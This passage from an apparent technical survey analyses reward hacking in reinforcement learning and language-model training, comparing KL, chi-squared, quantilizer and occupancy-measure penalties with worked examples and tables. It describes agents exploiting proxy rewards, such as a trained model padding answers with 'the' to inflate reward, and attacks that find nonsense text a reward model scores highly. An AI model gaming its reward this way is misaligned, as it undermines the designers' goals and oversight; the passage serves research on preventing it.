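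These tests measure the proxy reward, not its error, although two heavy-tailed parts would rarely have a light-tailed sum. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so Kwa and colleagues do not rule out extreme rewards elsewhere. Rewards over a finite set of texts cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but in practice it matters whether they follow a heavy-tailed curve up to values large enough to dominate the average.

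Newer measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a newer reward model, gave to answers to competition mathematics questions. The full set of scores was far from normally distributed, but the top 20 percent fitted a normal tail in all nine further examples it checked.

Attacks on the same reward model give a less reassuring result. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a small language model to find token patterns that the Skywork model scores highly, even when the text is nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the scores had a markedly heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The tail under an ordinary reference policy may differ, since these scores came from deliberately searching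 for high scores.

Tail measurements are easy to get wrong. Tails are usually summarized by the tail index, which is 0 for an exponential tail and 1/3 for the tail t⁻³. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated it for the toxicity scores of four language models on 30,000 prompts each. The first estimates, between 0.9 and 1.2, suggested extremely heavy tails, but they were an artifact of the scoring scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and squeezes the most toxic texts together near 1. On a scale without those limits, and using only the top 1 percent of scores, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. Zhou also points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates stay the same when the cutoff for the tail moves. The same statistical problems arise for reward models as for toxicity scorers.

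*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index separately for each prompt and uses it to decide how cautiously to select among sampled answers. The cutoff matters there too, because using only the few highest scores makes the estimate noisy, while using many brings in ordinary scores that carry little information about the tail.

Whether a reward has a heavy tail depends on the scale used to measure it, so designers can remove the tail by clipping or compressing the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that this would prevent catastrophic Goodhart but could create a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to limit the size of a huge loss.

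### Whether training would find such policies

The theorems prove that bad policies exist, but not that training reaches them. With a heavy-tailed proxy and a fixed β, the penalized objective has no maximum, because the average of exp(reward/β) is infinite. Many different policies then score extremely well. Kwa and colleagues expect that the KL is more likely to grow with the proxy reward than to shrink to zero, and if it grows, the true reward might grow too.

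They are more worried about a cap on KL, or a β that the training software adjusts toward a target. In their informal model, an agent can change the quality of its ordinary answers, the frequency of its exploits and the severity of each exploit. More severe exploits raise the proxy reward but use up KL. To stay within the cap, the agent must either exploit less often or give up some quality. Once exploits account for most of the reward, the agent loses less by giving up quality.

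The first test of the idea used best-of-n sampling on invented distributions, with the error and the true reward drawn independently. With a normal error, the true reward rose steadily up to n = 65,536. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then fell, peaking at an n between about 100 and 1,000 in five of six cases. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, it never rose noticeably above zero.

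Kwa and colleagues then trained the language model Pythia 1B with PPO, treating a reward model's score as the true reward. The proxy added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appears. The software adjusted β to steer the KL divergence toward a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat more often than usual. Later its answers consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on the settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find this kind of exploit when someone has built it into the reward, but it did not measure how often real reward models contain one.

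### Penalizing the squared ratio

In the first table, the χ² divergence rises as the KL falls. A short calculation explains why χ² is a better safeguard here. Let P be the agent's distribution and Q the reference policy's, and let the error X have mean μ and standard deviation σ under Q. Then

change in average error = E_Q[ (P/Q − 1)(X − μ) ] ≤ √χ² × σ

where E_Q is the average under the reference policy. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product by the square roots of the two average squares. The average square of P/Q − 1 is exactly χ², and the average square of X − μ is σ².

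In the example with the tail t⁻³, σ is about 0.87. A policy with a χ² of 1 can therefore gain at most 0.87 from error, and a gain of 15 requires a χ² of at least 300. The same bound applies to a loss of true reward, with the standard deviation of the true reward in place of σ. Unlike the earlier bound σ√(2K), this bound does not assume a normal distribution.

A χ² penalty works only if the error has finite variance. If the error exceeds t with probability t⁻¹·⁵, its average is finite but its variance is infinite. Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 to 1 percent then adds about 30 points to the average error, at a χ² of 3.1. Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000,000 to 0.001 percent adds the same amount but requires a χ² of only 0.1, and the same gain from errors above a billion requires only 0.003. χ² then fails in the same way as KL, though only with a heavier tail.

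The two penalties also produce different policies. With a χ² penalty, the multiplier on each answer's reference probability is a straight-line function of its reward instead of an exponential one:

π(y) / π₀(y) = (r(y) − τ) / (2β), or zero if this is negative

The constant τ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example with three responses, a χ² penalty with β = 0.5 gives the exploit a probability of 0.6 percent. If the exploit's proxy reward rises from 5 to 20, that probability rises to 2.1 percent. Under the KL penalty with β = 2, the same increase in reward raises the probability from 1 to 95 percent.

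*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on this difference. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used direct alignment algorithm whose formula contains the logarithm of π/π₀. The modified method, chi-squared preference optimization, adds π/π₀ to that logarithm, which amounts to penalizing χ² and KL together. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under the mixed penalty makes no answer more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does. Under KL alone, the limit is about exp(R/β). With R = 10 and β = 1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

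They address error from limited data and assume bounded rewards, which rules out heavy tails. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz step, a reward model's average error under a new policy is at most about √(1 + χ²) times its typical error under the reference. Penalizing χ² therefore penalizes uncertainty about the reward. From this they prove that, given enough data, their method does nearly as well as any policy that the reference data cover well. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with R, which they attribute to the standard model of human preferences.

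One example from Huang and colleagues has a safe action that the reference policy takes half the time, and two rare actions, one good and one bad, that it takes with probability 1/(2n) each. A dataset of n comparisons may contain neither rare action, so the learned reward can confuse them. With β near 1/√n, the mixed penalty keeps the bad action rare. Under the KL penalty, the bad action becomes at least as likely as the safe one when β is at most 1/(2 ln n). A larger β can help in this simple case, but they also give a more elaborate example in which no β works well for DPO.

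Zhang and colleagues tested a related family, the Rényi divergences, whose order-2 member equals ln(1 + χ²). They proved that limiting a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the proxy gain finite for a class of moderately heavy tails that excludes power laws such as t⁻³.

In their main experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a proxy whose scores they had raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but stretches the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and leveled off. But they used β = 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL, so the Rényi penalties were stronger as well as different in shape. The experiment does not separate the effect of strength from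 that of shape.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply a χ² penalty to occupancy measures, for which they prove a guarantee based on the same inequality.

### Capping the ratio, and total variation

A stricter approach limits the ratio π/π₀ directly. Cohen and colleagues list quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, as a close relative of KL regularization. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible behaviors by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their reference probabilities. No behavior becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, so the expected value of any nonnegative cost is at most 1/q times its value under that policy.

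If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, its chance under a quantilizer with q = 1 percent is at most one in ten thousand. The quantilizer's KL from the reference is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but another policy with the same KL could raise the disaster's chance to 38 percent. The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't depend on how much proxy reward the disaster brings, and it holds for errors with infinite variance as long as their average size is finite. Best-of-n sampling has a similar property. It can return a bad answer only if one appears among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance in a single sample.

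Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent maximizing proxy return under a cap on total variation distance from the reference policy will raise the probability only of actions that are optimal under the proxy. If it raised the probability of any other action, it could shift a little of that probability to an optimal action. This would increase the proxy return without increasing the total variation, so the original policy could not have been the best available. The theorem holds even when the reference policy is a perfect copy of a trusted one, whereas their main result about KL concerns learned imitations.

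The three-response example shows how much these choices matter. The table uses nearly the best β for the KL penalty and for the milder χ² penalty.

| Method | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, β = 1.25 | 62.0% | 34.2% | 3.8% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.1 | 0% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 2.07 | 1.83 |
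| χ² penalty, β = 0.005 | 0% | 69.3% | 30.7% | 2.92 | −0.15 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Total variation cap of 0.1 | 79.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 0.71 | −0.31 |

Under the total variation cap, the agent moves probability only to the exploit, and the good response gains nothing. The χ² penalty and the quantilizer do much better than KL because they keep the exploit rare while letting the agent drop the ordinary response. Both still fail if the designers allow too much optimization.

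The example favors these two methods because the good response is a hundred times more common than the exploit. If the reference policy gave both a probability of 0.1 percent, the quantilizer with q = 10 percent would raise each to only 1 percent, and the true reward would be −0.03, slightly below the reference policy's. A limit on the ratio restricts a valuable new behavior as much as an equally rare exploit. Quantilizers also need more computation when the designers want a large improvement, since finding one answer in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples from the reference policy.

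## Why small changes in action add up over long horizons

In a task with many steps, small departures from the reference policy in single actions can lead the agent into states that the reference policy rarely visits. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that monitors blood glucose and gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward reflects the patient's health, but the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin, so an agent that optimizes the proxy tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy. The two policies' doses are similar, but typical glucose levels under the agent are far outside the healthy range.

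The effect of a shortfall of insulin carries over from one step to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reduced dose leaves glucose 1 mg/dL higher at the next reading than the reference dose would, and that 1 percent of any excess fades between readings. The excess is then about 10 mg/dL after 10 readings and 63 after 100, and it levels off at 100. The difference in dose stays the same throughout, so a penalty on that difference is as small at the hundredth reading as at the first.

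### Four states and one small change

To prove that no action-level penalty rules this out, Laidlaw and colleagues built an environment with four states. They require only that the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. With r = 0.5, the environment looks like this:

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Time there under the reference policy |
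|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 37.5% |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 12.5% |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 12.5% |

The proxy equals the true reward in states 1 and 2, where the reference policy spends 75 percent of its time, and equals its negative in states 3 and 4. Both rewards have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, so their correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

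An agent that starts in state 1, 2 or 4 stays there whatever it does. In state 3 it can either stay or move to state 4, which it can never leave. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy moves with a probability of 1 percent at each step. Now let the agent move with a probability of 2 percent and copy the reference policy everywhere else. In state 3 the KL divergence is

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.0039 nats

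The agent starts in state 3 with probability 0.24875 and stays there with probability 0.98 at each step, so its occupancy of that state is

0.01 × 0.24875 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.98) = 0.083

The figure for the reference policy is 0.125. States 3 and 4 together always account for 25 percent of the time, so the occupancy of state 4 rises from 12.5 to 16.7 percent. The proxy return rises by 0.083 and the true return falls by the same amount, or 0.083 standard deviations.

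A larger γ lengthens the effective horizon, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. In the longer versions of the example, the reference policy moves to state 4 less often, and the agent again doubles the chance of moving there. The policies differ only in state 3, so the action-level KL in the table is the KL in that state times the share of time the agent spends there.

| γ | Chance of moving (reference, agent) | KL in state 3 | Action-level KL | Discounted sum of KL | Change in true return |
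|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1%, 2% | 0.0039 | 0.00033 | 0.033 | −0.083 |
| 0.999 | 0.1%, 0.2% | 0.00039 | 0.000032 | 0.032 | −0.083 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01%, 0.02% | 0.000039 | 0.0000032 | 0.032 | −0.083 |

The harm is the same in every row, but the action-level KL falls tenfold from each row to the next. Switching to χ² doesn't help, because the χ² divergence in state 3 also falls tenfold between the first two rows, from 0.0101 to 0.0010.

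The general theorem covers every f-divergence, a family that includes KL, χ² and total variation. For any correlation r between 0 and 1, any f-divergence averaged over steps, and any increasing function that turns this average into a penalty, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy beats the reference policy on the penalized objective but earns less true reward. The proof uses the same four states. Doubling the chance of moving raises the proxy reward by at least (1 − r)/8, and for any choice of penalty function, a γ close enough to 1 makes the penalty smaller than that.

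The theorem applies to penalties chosen before the environment, so it doesn't rule out a penalty adjusted to a known task length. The example is also a worst case, because the agent's only real choice is between two states where the proxy is exactly wrong. Any proxy gain is then an equal true loss, so the best policy under the penalty also does harm. With a KL penalty at β = 1 and γ = 0.99, that policy leaves state 3 almost at once and loses 0.24. A better proxy reduces the damage. At r = 0.9, doubling the chance of moving causes a loss of only 0.017.

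### Averaging the divergence or adding it up

The fifth column of the table hardly changes. As the task gets longer, the agent departs from the reference less at each step but takes more steps. The total departure, unlike the average per step, therefore reflects the harm at every horizon.

A penalty on the sum still fails if the extra proxy reward grows just as fast. In the example, reward arrives at every step, so the discounted sum of the extra reward is 8.3 at γ = 0.99 and 83 at γ = 0.999. For the penalty to outweigh it, β has to exceed about 250 in the first case and 2,600 in the second. A KL budget avoids this problem because it caps divergence regardless of the reward. A penalty on the sum also works better when the agent receives one reward of limited size at the end of the task, as a language model usually does for a finished answer.

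The sum has a direct interpretation as the KL between whole trajectories. Under a policy π, the probability of a trajectory is

p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where p stands for the environment's probabilities. The reference policy π₀ acts in the same environment, so these factors cancel when one trajectory probability is divided by the other. The logarithm of the ratio is then

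Σₜ ln( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) )

Averaging over the agent's own trajectories turns term t into the KL between the two policies' choices in the state the agent has reached at step t. This gives the chain rule:

total KL = expected value of Σₜ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π₀(· | sₜ) )

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that regularizing over states and regularizing over full trajectories are equivalent when there is no discounting. The same argument covers discounting if we treat the task as ending after each step with probability 1 − γ. Step t then happens with probability γᵗ, so the discounted sum of per-step KLs is the total KL of this randomly ending task.

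A limit on total KL also limits the shift in the states visited. Each trajectory determines the state in which the randomly ending task stops, and the distribution of that state is the occupancy measure. Grouping trajectories by their last state cannot increase the KL, just as grouping outcomes could not in the bound on a single rare event. The KL between the two occupancy measures is therefore at most the discounted sum of the action-level KLs. In the example, the KL between the occupancy measures is 0.014 nats and the sum is 0.033 nats.

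By Pinsker's inequality, if the total KL is K, no event's probability can change by more than √(K/2). With K = 0.033, the occupancy of state 4 could rise by at most 13 percentage points, and it rises by 4.2. Since the true reward lies between −1 and 1, capping the total KL at 0.033 would still let the true return fall, but by no more than 0.26.

The bound on rare events also applies to whole trajectories, so the event can be anything that happens during the task, such as a dangerous fall in glucose. The reference probability must then cover the whole task, and it usually grows with the task's length.

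### The price of a total budget

A small divergence of 0.01 nats per action adds up to 20 nats over 2,000 actions. That is enough to guarantee an outcome that has a probability of two in a billion under the reference policy. If the designers instead cap the total at 20 nats, the divergence allowed per action shrinks as the task gets longer. The last column shows how often an agent that divides this total evenly among its actions can take an action that the reference policy takes 1 percent of the time.

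| Actions in the task | KL per action (nats) | Highest chance of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 2.7% |
| 20,000 | 0.001 | 1.5% |
| 200,000 | 0.0001 | 1.1% |

If a very long task has a fixed limit on total divergence from the reference policy, the agent can barely improve on that policy when the improvement requires many separate decisions. It can still use all of the allowed divergence on one action that the reference policy would almost never take. A per-step cap restricts such large departures but lets small ones add up, so restricting both requires a cap as well as a total limit.

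Total KL also penalizes differences that don't matter. A robot that has to go ten cells right and ten cells down can choose among 184,756 shortest routes. If the reference policy picks one at random and the agent always takes the same one, the total KL is ln 184,756, or 12.1 nats. That exceeds a budget of 10 nats, even though both policies reach the same cell at the same time. If the robot then works in that cell for 2,000 steps, the KL between the two policies' distributions of time across cells is below 0.05 nats.

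### When the choice makes no difference

In much of today's language-model training, a whole answer counts as one action, and comparing policies by their actions gives the same result as comparing them by their occupancy measures. Both policies receive prompts from the same source. The probability of a prompt and answer together is the prompt's probability times the policy's probability of the answer, so the prompt's probability cancels in the ratio between the two policies. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two comparisons then agree for every f-divergence.

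They prove a similar result for text generated token by token, where the state is all the text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so no two routes reach the same state. The KL between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the action-level KLs. This result covers only KL, and it means that a small average KL per token can still add up to a large divergence over a long text, as it can for a robot. In a chat experiment, Cohen and colleagues found that longer conversations strayed from the reference policy at least as much as shorter ones with the same total KL budget. They therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

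Outside text generation, these conditions rarely hold. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that many environments are random, and that even in a predictable one, several sequences of actions usually lead to the same state. This overlap matters more than the randomness. If the state recorded every past action and observation, the environment's probabilities would cancel as they do in the chain rule, and the equality would still hold. But designers usually care about a less detailed state, such as the patient's glucose level rather than the record of every dose, or the files a coding agent leaves behind rather than its transcript. Many histories then end in the same state, so total KL is only an upper bound on how far the distribution of states has moved.

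### The older form of the problem

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's demonstrations, had already met this problem. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's errors compound, so its performance gap with the expert can grow with the square of the task's length.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result for costs between 0 and 1 per step. If the imitator errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, its expected extra cost over T steps is at most T²ε. The imitator has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake at each step, and that mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states where it keeps making mistakes until the end. With an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost over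 100 steps can therefore be up to 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step. Total cost can't exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. At the same error rate, both equal 1,000 over 1,000 steps, so the bound no longer rules out any possible cost.

The extra cost grows quadratically with T in some tasks, but not where the expert could recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uTε if ε is measured in the states the imitator visits and one wrong action adds at most u to the cost of the remaining steps when the expert takes over afterwards. If recovery takes only a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows linearly with T. A KL penalty is already measured in the agent's own states, but that helps little if a single mistake can affect the rest of the task.

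State 4 in the earlier example has no exit, which makes u as large as it can be. Suppose instead that the agent returned from state 4 to state 3 with probability one half at each step. Doubling the chance of moving from state 3 to state 4, from 1 to 2 percent, would then raise state 4's long-run share of the time spent in these two states from 2.0 to 3.8 percent. Without an exit, the share rises from 50 to 67 percent. Small per-step differences are therefore most dangerous when their effects persist, and a long task with quick recovery can be safer than a shorter one without it.

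Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revisited the quadratic bound and found that much of it came from the older analysis. They trained the imitator with the logarithmic loss, which rewards it for giving high probability to the expert's actions, and bounded its error over whole trajectories instead of single steps. If the total reward stays within a fixed range and the same policy parameters are used at every step, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on task length. If each step can earn up to 1 point, the reward lost by the imitator grows linearly with task length for an expert that always makes the same choice in the same state, but can still grow quadratically for one that chooses at random. In a simulated walking task, the imitator's shortfall relative to the total reward did not grow with task length. Controlling error over the whole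 trajectory plays the same role as a total KL budget in reinforcement learning.

Errors can add up faster when actions are continuous, as insulin doses are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs tasks in which a smooth imitator's error can grow exponentially. One of its bounds grows by a factor of 17/16 per step, or about 380-fold over 100 steps, up to a ceiling. The chain-rule bound still applies in these tasks because it requires no assumptions about how the environment responds.

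### Language models that act in many steps

Laidlaw and colleagues expect action-level and occupancy regularization to differ once developers train language models over long conversations or with software tools. Such training is now common, and recent work on it has encountered the difference between regularizing individual tokens and regularizing behavior over a whole task.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the chain rule to a turn, meaning everything the model writes before its environment responds. If the KL at each token is at most δ and a turn has at most L tokens, the KL over the turn is at most Lδ. By Pinsker's inequality, a cap of 0.001 nats per token limits the change in any event's probability at one token to 2.2 percentage points. Over a turn of 2,000 tokens, the bound rises to 100 percentage points and no longer constrains the change.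 *TeamTR* (2026) uses the same decomposition for teams of language-model agents to convert a cap on the average token-level KL into a bound on the shift in occupancy. Both papers compare a policy with its own earlier version during training rather than with a fixed reference policy, but the arithmetic is the same.

Signs of the problem also appear in training. *RTPO* (2026) reports that in long tasks, clipping the update at each token is not enough to correct the drift between the policy that generated the training data and the one being updated. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) finds that plain reinforcement learning can over-amplify control tokens, which disrupts the structure of the model's tool calls and can make training collapse. A per-token average can hide such a change. If five tokens in a trajectory of 2,000 each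 diverge by 4 nats and the rest don't diverge at all, the average is 0.01 nats. These results concern training stability, so they support the mechanism but don't measure how often it leads to exploits.

Common software also penalizes less than the total KL divergence. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that adding a KL loss at each token gives at best part of the gradient of the total KL, because it ignores how a token affects later divergence. Suppose an early tool call leads an agent into a situation where it departs sharply from the reference policy. The loss discourages the later departures but not the call that led to them.

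*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) nevertheless recommends the token-level version for reasoning models and agents. The full gradient penalizes every token for all the divergence that follows it, and Zhang and Ba find that this doesn't help when texts are long and rewards are reliable. They also replace the fixed reference policy with a moving average of the agent's past parameters. With this change and a more accurate KL estimate, a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine scored 45.8 percent on the HotpotQA benchmark, up from 29.7 percent with standard GRPO. But a defence against reward hacking can't assume reliable rewards, and a reference policy that follows the agent doesn't set a fixed limit on how far the agent can drift in total.

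Useful behavior can also build up over many steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains from multi-turn training mainly to carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, and less to consistently better single actions. A total KL budget tight enough to stop harmful drift could therefore also block some of the improvement developers want from long-horizon training.

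## Regularizing which states are visited: the guarantee and the algorithm

Occupancy regularization directly limits changes in the states the agent visits. An action-level penalty can miss these changes over a long task. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that an occupancy penalty with the right divergence and strength guarantees a lower bound on the agent's true return.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

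The guarantee requires a definition of a reasonable proxy. Training an agent on the negative of the true reward would lower the true return, but few people would call this reward hacking, because the negative was never a plausible proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues use the reference policy to represent the behavior that designers had in mind when they chose the proxy.

Take all the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, weighted by their occupancy. From each reward, subtract its average under the reference policy, then divide by its standard deviation there. Call the result S for the proxy and T for the true reward. The proxy is r-correlated if

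r = E₀[ S × T ]

is positive, where E₀ is the average under the reference policy's occupancy measure. In the simplified garden with three conditions (watered plants, dry plants and the sprinkler), r is 0.88. The correlation is this high because the reference policy rarely enters the sprinkler.

Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when an agent optimized for an r-correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A proxy is hackable if this happens for some policy that maximizes it. The definition is narrower than that of Skalse and colleagues because it compares the agent only with the reference policy. A smaller improvement than designers hoped for does not count as hacking, since they would still be better off than with the reference policy.

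Correlation puts no limit on how wrong the proxy can be in states the reference policy never visits. Some earlier work on robust reinforcement learning assumed that the proxy stays within a fixed distance of the true reward everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues found that assumption unusable, because in many realistic cases the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

### A lower bound on the true return

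Let the proxy gain be the agent's improvement over the reference policy in proxy return, measured in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the reference policy. Define the true gain in the same way. If χ² is the divergence of the agent's occupancy measure from the reference policy's, then

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ) / r

Suppose r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and the agent's proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the agent may still have improved, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

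The proof takes a few lines. After the centering and scaling, S and T both average zero under the reference policy, so the agent's average of S is the proxy gain and its average of T is the true gain. Now consider D = S − rT, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the reference policy its average is zero and its average square is

1 − 2r × r + r² = 1 − r²

The agent visits the same pairs with different frequencies. To turn its average of D into an average under the reference policy, multiply by the ratio of the two occupancies, μ/μ₀. Subtracting the reference policy's own average of D changes nothing, because that average is zero. This gives

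agent's average of D = E₀[ (μ/μ₀ − 1) × D ]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied as in the earlier χ² bound on proxy error, then gives

proxy gain − r × true gain ≤ √(1 − r²) × √χ²

Solving for the true gain gives the theorem. If both rewards depend only on the state, the same proof works with the share of time spent in each state, regardless of the actions taken.

The guarantee is relative to the reference policy. A corollary states that if the reference policy is close to the best possible policy, an agent with a bound of zero or more is at least as close. If the reference policy is poor, an agent with a positive bound may still be far from the best policy.

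### From the bound to a penalty

The agent can't maximize its true return directly, but it can maximize the bound. Multiplying the right-hand side by r and by σ, the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, and dropping a constant leaves

maximize J(π, proxy) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

With r = 0.8 and σ = 10, λ is 6. No penalty is needed when the proxy is perfectly correlated with the true reward. As the correlation weakens, λ increases but never exceeds σ.

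In the simplified garden, σ is 1.98 and λ is 0.95. The table shows the penalty applied to the two policies from the earlier example. Changes are in points of reward per step, relative to the reference policy.

| Policy | χ² | Change in proxy return | Penalty | Change after penalty | Lower bound on true change | Actual true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 0.51 | +1.34 | 0.68 | +0.66 | +0.78 | +1.44 |
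| Exploit | 80 | +3.14 | 8.46 | −5.32 | −6.27 | −5.76 |

Without the penalty, the exploit has more than twice the diligent policy's advantage, but the penalty drops it far below the reference policy, mainly because the exploit spends 90 times as long in the sprinkler.

The penalty also works in the four-state environment where every action-level penalty fails. If the correlation r is 0.5 and the agent moves a share δ of its time from state 3 to state 4, the proxy return rises by 2δ. The χ² divergence between the state occupancies is 16δ², so the penalty is √0.75 × 4δ, or about 3.5δ. The penalty therefore exceeds the gain for shifts of every size, whatever the discount factor. The same is true at every other correlation in that environment.

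Taking the square root of χ² makes the penalty shrink in proportion to δ, as the proxy gain does. A penalty proportional to χ² itself would shrink with δ², so a small enough harmful shift would always gain more proxy reward than the penalty took away.

For the same reason, mixing a policy that fails the test with the reference policy can't make it pass. Suppose a coin toss at the start of each task decides whether to run the agent or the reference policy. In the case with a χ² of 4, this halves the proxy gain to 0.5 and reduces χ² to 1. The bound rises from −0.25 to −0.125, so the possible loss is smaller, but the bound is still negative.

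### Improvements the bound cannot certify

The theorem requires the agent to stay within the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits at least occasionally, because χ² is infinite otherwise. If the agent can improve only by doing something the reference policy never does, the bound can't guarantee the improvement.

Staying among familiar states is not always enough to make the bound positive. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for every r between 0 and 1 there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards without visiting any new states, yet the bound is never above zero. In their construction for r = 0.5, the agent meets situation A two-thirds of the time and situation B one-third of the time. It has a real choice only in A, where the reference policy picks each of two actions equally often.

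| Situation and action | Share of time under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Another possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first action | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, second action | 1/3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Always taking the first action in A raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.33 and the true return from 0 to 0.67. The true gain is 0.82 standard deviations, but the bound is −0.60. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives another reward with the same average, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy as the true reward. Under this reward, the same policy loses 0.33. A better proof wouldn't help, because a designer who knows only the proxy and its correlation can't tell which of the two rewards is the true one.

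For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues also constructed an environment where the bound can be positive and maximizing it produces a policy that is optimal for the true reward. They found no general condition that separates the two kinds of environment, so they rely on experiments to show that the bound is useful in practice.

A weak proxy restricts what the bound can certify. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². Putting this into the theorem gives

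bound ≤ √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r

With a χ² of 1, the highest possible bound is 0.10 at r = 0.2, 0.27 at r = 0.5, 0.50 at r = 0.8 and 0.72 at r = 0.95. The bound increases with r even though the theorem divides by r, because the penalty term more than offsets the division. Laidlaw and colleagues mistakenly describe the bound as decreasing in r at one point.

For a fixed policy, the bound also rises with r, so designers can safely underestimate r but not overestimate it. Take a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 2. If designers believe r is 0.8, they calculate a guaranteed gain of 0.19. If r is really 0.6, the correct bound is −0.22, and they may have approved a policy that does harm. Since r depends on the true reward, they can't calculate it from the training data and would have to estimate it, for instance by paying experts to score a sample of the reference policy's behavior.

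Changing λ doesn't remove the difficulty with rare behavior. If an exploit earns more proxy reward than a good new policy and has the same χ² or less, it scores higher on the penalized objective at every λ. Raising λ from a small value to a large one moves the optimum from the exploit to something close to the reference policy.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, object that methods that stay near a safe reference suppress legitimate improvement along with hacking. Their alternative needs no reference policy. When a new experience has a surprising reward, the method simulates further training with and without it, and discards the experience if including it leads to a policy with a lower value under the agent's current estimates. But the method must start from a set of experiences free of exploits, so it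 too relies on examples of acceptable behavior.

### Low error on the training data

Making a learned reward model more accurate helps meet the theorem's first requirement, but it doesn't replace the penalty. If the model's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward there, then r is at least 1 − ε. In the garden, the squared error is 100 in the sprinkler and zero elsewhere, so its average is 1. This is 24 percent of the true reward's variance, so r must be at least 0.76. Its actual value is 0.88.

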